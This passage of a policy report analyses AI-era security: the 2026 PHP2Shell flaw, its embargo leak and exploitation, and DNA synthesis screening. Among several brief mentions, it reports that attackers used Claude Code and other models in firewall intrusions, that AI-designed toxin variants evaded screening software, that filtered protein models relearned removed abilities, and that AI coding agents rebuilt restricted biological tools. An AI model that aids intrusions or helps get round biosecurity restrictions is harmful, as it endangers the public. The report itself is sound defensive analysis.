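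Section 2 is also meant to help organisations with little expertise of their own. It directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to expand AI-based defensive services and to make security tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate".

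A frontier model on its own would do little for a rural hospital. Most of the hospital's software comes from suppliers, so if the model found a flaw, the hospital could only report it and wait for a fix. The hospital would gain more from having someone to install updates promptly. The order's grant clause doesn't fund that, since it directs officials to look for existing money for applicants developing AI tools to detect flaws. Another clause expands federal recruitment of cybersecurity specialists, but they would work for the government rather than the hospital.

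Agencies had to set up the clearinghouse and the help for local operators by 2 July. A week later, the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The service also said it was unclear how agencies would pay for the extra help to states and local authorities.

### The PHP flaw that nobody could agree how to fix

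In October 2026, problems in PHP strained this whole process of discovery, repair and installation. Two years earlier, the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the language's developers, had arranged PHP's first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the problems the auditors had reported, a developer noticed signs of a worse one. If a request to a website used up its allotted memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. In theory, an attacker could exploit this to take control of the server.

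Nobody could show how to do it, and every possible fix had a serious drawback. One would have broken some existing software, another could have given attackers a new way to knock websites offline, and a third required changes to many add-ons by outside developers. The security team made decisions by consensus but could not reach agreement, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and also blamed a lack of resources.

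The foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but the alarm came from a later audit, which the security firm Calif began on 30 July under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. Twelve days later, a Calif researcher reported a way to run code on a server without logging in, using the problem the developers had noticed in 2024. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem on the same day. On 24 August, Wiz, another security company, reported a further route of attack.

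These dates are probably the best argument for giving defenders powerful models early. Three teams found the same problem within two weeks, so an attacker with similar tools could have found it too. But PHP's developers already knew about the underlying fault, so the flaw was not purely an AI discovery. The August reports proved that somebody could exploit it, and the repair then became the foundation's top priority.

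The public got the patch 71 days after the first of those reports, even with people working through weekends. It also fixed a second flaw, in which an error could leave PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier visitor's request. The patch came out six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, close to the top of the range for the buffer.

### The last two days of the embargo

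The foundation and its partners used part of those 71 days to get the fix to the biggest web hosts, the companies that run servers for other people's websites. They planned to release the fix to everyone on 22 October.

At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working against several targets. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif deleted the video, but copies spread. The foundation brought the release forward by a day but said it could not publish immediately because the fix was still being packaged.

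Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages, had received the patch in advance so that its customers could update the moment the embargo ended. Early on 21 October, while the embargo was still in force, it published packages containing the fix, which let attackers study the fix while everyone else waited for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the decision, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (ericlbarnes, 2026) argues that those reports do not withstand scrutiny.

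Amazon gave Lorenc some support the next day. In a statement quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), it said it had found an attempt from 17 October to use the flaws against MadPot, its network of decoy servers. At least one attacker therefore seems to have known about them before the leak. Even so, Chainguard protected its own customers by increasing the danger to everyone else, when the official patch was only hours away.

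Website owners had few good options during those hours. Programmers suggested temporary measures, such as blocking certain kinds of upload, but the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard warned that only the patch would really work. Greig reported that companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).

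The PHP project had scheduled the patch for 14:00 UTC on 21 October and released it that day.

### Who could install the patch

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP at all, then looking for the right package and checking whether it had installed.

The people running the oldest systems could not get a patch from the PHP project, which had stopped supporting versions before 8.2. The security service VirusTotal identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, Greig reported. At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, used an unsupported version. Only 85,000, fewer than 2%, had been running the newest releases available just before the emergency. These figures do not measure how many of the systems an attacker could have broken into. Cisco's security researchers estimated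 that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit the flaws multiplied soon after the release. Successful attacks were harder to confirm, and two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, announced some and then retracted the claims. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that by 25 October several experts had worked out how to exploit the flaws.

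By the next day, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Those break-ins show that attackers have a working method, but not how many real systems they have entered. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that, as of 30 October, researchers knew of no compromised site that used WordPress, the popular website software written in PHP.

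The most serious known attack was on firewalls, the devices that organisations buy to keep intruders out. The security company Dream attributed it to a Chinese group, partly because of the language and tools involved. The attackers started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed it to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that matched their method. They got into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October, according to Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. (Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, gives 25, a count that includes management servers.)

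The attackers left only a backdoor on 22 of the firewalls. They concentrated on two that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and obtained passwords and private keys there. Dream thought the attackers probably still had access when it published its findings.

The attackers had AI help too, though it is unclear how much. Dream found that they had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The attackers also needed a separate flaw in the Linux operating system to take full control, and had adapted their method to this make of firewall.

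Owners of firewalls that contain PHP usually cannot update PHP themselves and have to wait for the manufacturer to do it, so a PHP patch does not immediately help them.

### Emergency or overreaction?

In December, Irei asked whether the industry had overreacted to the pair of flaws that researchers named PHP2Shell. The mass hacking many people feared did not happen, but that is poor evidence that the precautions were unnecessary, because the largest hosts had the fix before the public release and many owners had shut their sites.

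Whittaker (2026) had expected a wave of attacks, but concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the embargo had largely held. He thought defenders were also lucky, because these flaws were hard to exploit. Attackers generally had to tailor their method to each kind of target, which took days and gave owners time to patch. The next flaw in software this widely used may be exploitable everywhere on the first day.

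The embargo held for ten weeks, which is impressive given how many companies knew about it. It failed in the last two days, and better discipline at two companies would have prevented most of the damage. The earlier delay is more worrying because nobody broke any rules. PHP's developers had the first signs of the problem in 2024 and, for understandable reasons, did not finish a repair. The security team has since begun moving to majority decisions, and the foundation says its leaders would now hear about a stalled repair much sooner.

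On 23 November another flaw reopened the same route of attack, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026). Owners who had managed one emergency update in October had to organise a second within five weeks.

### What governments contributed

The most useful government contribution may have been funding a 2024 audit, two years before the emergency, that led a developer to the first signs of the flaw. The Sovereign Tech Agency, which the German government funds, paid for it. But finding flaws helps less if the people who have to fix them are too busy. Whittaker notes that reports to PHP are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies use the language without paying their share. A government that funds audits should probably set aside money for repairs too.

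On the day of the release, CISA advised all organisations to patch immediately and said it had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws (gHale, 2026, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*). It did not order civilian federal agencies to patch until 26 October, when it added the flaws to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to use. The agencies had until 29 October to comply, five days after most of the attacks on the firewalls.

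CISA could apparently have acted sooner. Its rules for the catalogue count attempted attacks as well as successful ones, and Amazon had published evidence of an attempt by 22 October. An order that day could have made agencies look for affected devices before the attackers did, though it would not have fixed a firewall whose manufacturer had no patch ready. According to Greig, it was unclear how many federal systems used PHP. An agency can inventory its software at any time, so that it doesn't have to spend the first day of an emergency doing so.

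The episode offers only limited evidence about the Treasury's clearinghouse. In its account of how the flaws came to light, the PHP Foundation credits companies with the scanning and with confirming the danger, and does not mention the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse may still have helped, since a body that handles secret flaws may not be credited publicly. But three teams sent the same small group of developers reports about the same underlying problem, and the clearinghouse is supposed to prevent such duplication. In this case, the duplication also helped convince the developers that the danger was real.

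CISA has used its catalogue to set patching deadlines for federal agencies since 2021, so its use of the catalogue is not evidence that the June order changed much.

### Proving that a flaw cannot exist

Patching flaws one at a time keeps defenders in a race with attackers. A slower approach is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program cannot fail in a particular way. Somebody writes a precise statement, such as "the program never reads memory it should not", and a proof that the code satisfies it. A separate program checks every step of the proof.

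Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. Verifying the core of seL4, an operating system designed for security, took 20 person-years. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Anthropic described the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

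The proof checker rejects faulty proofs, so people don't have to trust Claude's reasoning. They still have to read the statement Claude proved, because a valid proof of the wrong property would not protect the software's users.

The proofs also cover less than "123 verified libraries" might suggest. For one library, written for a type of processor called RISC-V, they show that certain test programs, which do only one thing at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that use the library to do several things at once. Software without memory errors can also have other faults, such as sending a patient's records to the wrong person.

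PHP's two flaws were memory errors, so this kind of proof suits them. A failed proof might have drawn attention to the danger in 2024, but developers would still have had to decide whether to break existing websites or outside add-ons. A proof about the newest version also would not protect the owners of the 758,000 addresses running unsupported versions. Verification therefore looks most promising for small, widely reused components, where one proof can protect many programs, and for new software, which has no existing users to disrupt.

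### Who benefits from a head start

A head start helped defenders in the PHP case. They found a working attack in August, and the biggest hosts had a fix before most attackers knew what to look for. The flaw would not have stayed secret for long even if they had left it alone, since someone was already trying to exploit it on 17 October.

The benefits were uneven. Whether somebody competent maintains the software and can change it seems to matter more than the size of the organisation that uses it. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, noted that how quickly an organisation responds might depend substantially on its size. But a bakery that uses a large hosting company for its website may have got the patch without doing anything, while a clinic that runs its own server had to notice the news, work out whether it used PHP and find somebody to install the update.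 An organisation with US government connections was exposed through a firewall.

Who gets restricted models first affects how many people they help protect. A bank that uses one to check its own systems mostly protects itself and its customers. The developers of PHP can protect millions of websites with the same effort, provided they have enough people to fix the flaws the model finds. Choosing trusted partners mainly from AI companies' existing customers could leave such developers out.

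Early access can even leave some people worse off for a time. When defenders find more flaws, developers release more patches, and attackers can use each patch to locate the flaw it fixes. People running an unsupported version of PHP in October received no patch for flaws that had been made public.

To solve that problem, the clinic needs a technician, or a hosting company that will take over its server, rather than better models. CISA could arrange this help under the part of Section 2 that lets it expand federal cybersecurity services. Congress would probably have to fund it, because the order relies on existing budgets.

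## Screening DNA orders: a safeguard outside the model

An attacker can exploit a flaw in PHP with little more than a computer, but someone who gets an AI model to help with a biological weapon still needs physical materials. These may include synthetic DNA, which companies make to order from a sequence the customer sends. A company that checks the sequence and the customer before shipping can stop a dangerous order, regardless of what help the customer got from an AI model.

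The American think tank IFP considers synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene, because an order identifies both the customer and what they want. An AI developer often has less information about its users.

In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain that biosecurity specialists at first divided the AI risk in two. Chatbots might "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge they lacked, while specialised biological models might "raise the ceiling" on what experts could do. Screening DNA orders can catch either kind of user, though it should work better against novices, who are more likely to order something already known to be dangerous.

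### From order to shipment

When a university laboratory orders a gene, the supplier's software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for further review, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. A flagged order may be legitimate, since a vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated research makes sense. If these checks are unsatisfactory, the supplier can refuse the order and report it.

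Real attackers are extremely rare. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity policy at the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, said that "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Almost all flagged orders therefore come from innocent customers. If a supplier handles 100,000 orders a year and flags 1% of them, its staff will review 1,000 orders and probably find no attacker. The rarity of attackers also makes screening hard to evaluate, because nobody can tell how many people it has deterred.

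### The 2025 study of AI-designed proteins

Software that looks for resemblance to known threats may miss a new design. In 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft realised that the screening software used by major suppliers often missed AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins. They and their colleagues tested this and published the results in *Science* in October 2025.

Researchers used AI models to generate 76,080 variants of 72 proteins of concern, mostly toxins, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Another AI tool predicted which variants were likely to work. Four developers of screening software then ran the sequences through their products. The software flagged nearly all the natural proteins but missed many of the variants. After the developers updated it, the software still missed about 3% of the potentially dangerous sequences.

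That 3% doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success, because the team worked entirely on computers and nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have worked. A real buyer would also have to pass the customer check. Somewhat reassuringly, a later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and evade the updated software.

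The team handled the discovery much as security researchers handle a software flaw. They alerted the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, and biosecurity experts in federal agencies, and helped develop the updates before publishing. Researchers who want the most sensitive data must still apply to an independent organisation. The update also had to reach far fewer people than a PHP patch.

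Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) later gave the four updated products a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved on their first results. One of the original products had raised too many false alarms, which matters when staff have to review each one. Wittmann and colleagues concluded that the updated software works against widely used design tools but would fail if much better ones appeared. Several of the researchers work for companies that make the software or sell DNA, so an independent test would be useful.

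The proposed next step is software that predicts what a protein would do, whether or not it resembles a known threat. *Beyond sequence similarity* recommends starting with toxins, the easiest case, before moving on to more complicated functions. But as of July 2026 no such system was ready for suppliers to use.

### How long restrictions on biological AI tools last

Some developers of biological AI models try to limit misuse by leaving data on dangerous viruses out of training. Others keep the tool private and choose who can use it. On 26 October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published findings on both approaches.

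Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. They trained models of several sizes with and without data on viruses. The models trained without it were worse at predictions about viral proteins but about as good at other predictions. The effect was larger in bigger models, which is encouraging because bigger models are likely to be more capable.

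The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing data, and most of the lost ability came back at modest cost. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might last longer in models much larger than those studied. Maiwald and colleagues caution that they measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Because filtering alone does not last, they suggest controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data.

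Keeping a tool private has a different weakness, which is that AI agents may be able to rebuild some of its functions. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild selected functions of three biological tools. The agents worked without internet access and got the training data, 12 hours of computing and either a short summary of the tool or the full paper describing it. The best agents matched the originals on the chosen measure for two of the tools, including one whose code is not public.

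No agent clearly rebuilt the third and most complex tool. One scored highly by returning known structures instead of designing new ones. The agents may also have remembered published work from training, and the researchers gave them data that an imitator would otherwise have to find. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hiding the code is a weak barrier for simpler tools, but much weaker evidence about the most advanced ones. One leading model refused the task, but others, including open-weight models, attempted it.

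A check on DNA orders still works after a restriction of this kind fails, because it applies no matter which tool produced the design. But the two safeguards are not fully independent, because sequence matching is most likely to miss buyers who have an unrestricted design tool. Checks on the customer will therefore matter more as design tools improve.

The British institute carries attacks on simulated networks through to the end. No responsible tester would do the same with a biological attack, so evidence about these layers will remain more indirect than evidence about hacking.

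### American, British and European rules

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organisations started working on ways to prevent misuse after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. Companies in the industry consortium now commit to a shared protocol, and several screening tools are free, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026).

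In April 2024, the US government told scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed its screening framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it will not take full effect until October 2027. That will be 29 months after Trump's order, and the best AI models will have improved several times over in that period.

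The new policy is stricter than the old one, which relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the requirements. Federally funded scientists must buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the standards agency NIST has verified. NIST will test the software and the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

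A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One scientist's violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to police their laboratories. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects this to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

The policy binds only recipients of government funding, so other private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, address the gap, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law covering every supplier. Sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills in the next Congress, where NTI hopes for an early vote.

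The British government published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen orders and customers. The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a planned Biotech Act, but these cannot apply until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a final text. New Zealand has also proposed rules, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*.

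### Other suppliers, machines and countries

A supplier that screens has to pay for software and staff, and may lose impatient customers to a rival that doesn't screen. The White House acknowledges in the policy that responsible companies have had to compete on these terms. The new rule helps, because a supplier that wants to sell to American universities must now screen at least those orders, and may decide it is simpler to screen everyone. The rule gives suppliers with only private customers no such reason to screen.

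The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). These would be large improvements, but an average is a poor measure of protection when an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Sentinel Bio also wants policies and public reports to leave attackers unsure which suppliers are careless. NIST could follow this advice by publishing industry-wide results and giving each supplier its own results privately.

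Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, are harder to supervise because no supplier sees each order. Under the American policy, a new machine must not run a job unless verified screening software has approved it, with limited exceptions for offline use. Because the check is built into the machine, a laboratory cannot easily skip it.

The policy does not cover machines already in laboratories. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many are in use, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or replace them. A government could pay for the exchange. That would cost more than a rule, but it would take the machines out of use years before they wore out.

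National rules also apply only within a country's borders, and DNA is easy to ship across them. A government may hesitate to regulate first because doing so could put its own suppliers at a disadvantage. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* presents a free, automated system that also works on benchtop machines and keeps customers' sequences private. This gives governments less reason to hesitate, though reviewing flagged orders and checking customers would still cost money.

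Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects the American market to bring about some of the screening abroad that diplomacy has not secured. If foreign suppliers must screen orders to sell in the United States, they may also screen orders elsewhere. This is plausible for large exporters, but a small company that sells only in its own region would face little pressure to screen.

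Gronvall notes that even perfect screening would leave other routes to a dangerous pathogen. She supports screening as one measure among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

### Duties, money and inspectors

The DNA synthesis industry has built screening software, written a shared protocol and repaired a serious weakness without any law requiring it to, but companies that screen cannot make their competitors do so. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

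AI companies have an obvious interest in a safeguard that another industry operates. The manufacturers' support is more persuasive because they would have to do the screening. But those that already screen would also gain from a law that imposed the same costs on their rivals. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Established suppliers could press for paperwork that a small newcomer could not afford. Free software and a standard based on test results would make that harder.

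Governments also have to check that suppliers screen every order, which inspectors can do by placing realistic test orders. Inspectors need legal protection to do this and, for the most sensitive cases, access to secret information. Suppliers also need somewhere to report suspicious orders. Each supplier sees only its own customers, while the FBI can compare suspicious orders from all suppliers and question the people who placed them.

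The American policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary practice to verification, but doubts that the agency will have enough money to do so much work in so little time. By IFP's count, fewer than 50 people in the world work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, so even a modest budget could make a difference. If NIST cannot afford the tests, the government will again rely on suppliers' own assurances.

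Only governments can extend the duty across borders. Under Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, members must take "any necessary measures" to prevent anyone on their territory from developing or acquiring such weapons. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* suggests that the article may oblige members to require screening now that screening can be free. No government has to accept that reading, but one that wants to regulate could cite it when its suppliers complain that they will lose business abroad.
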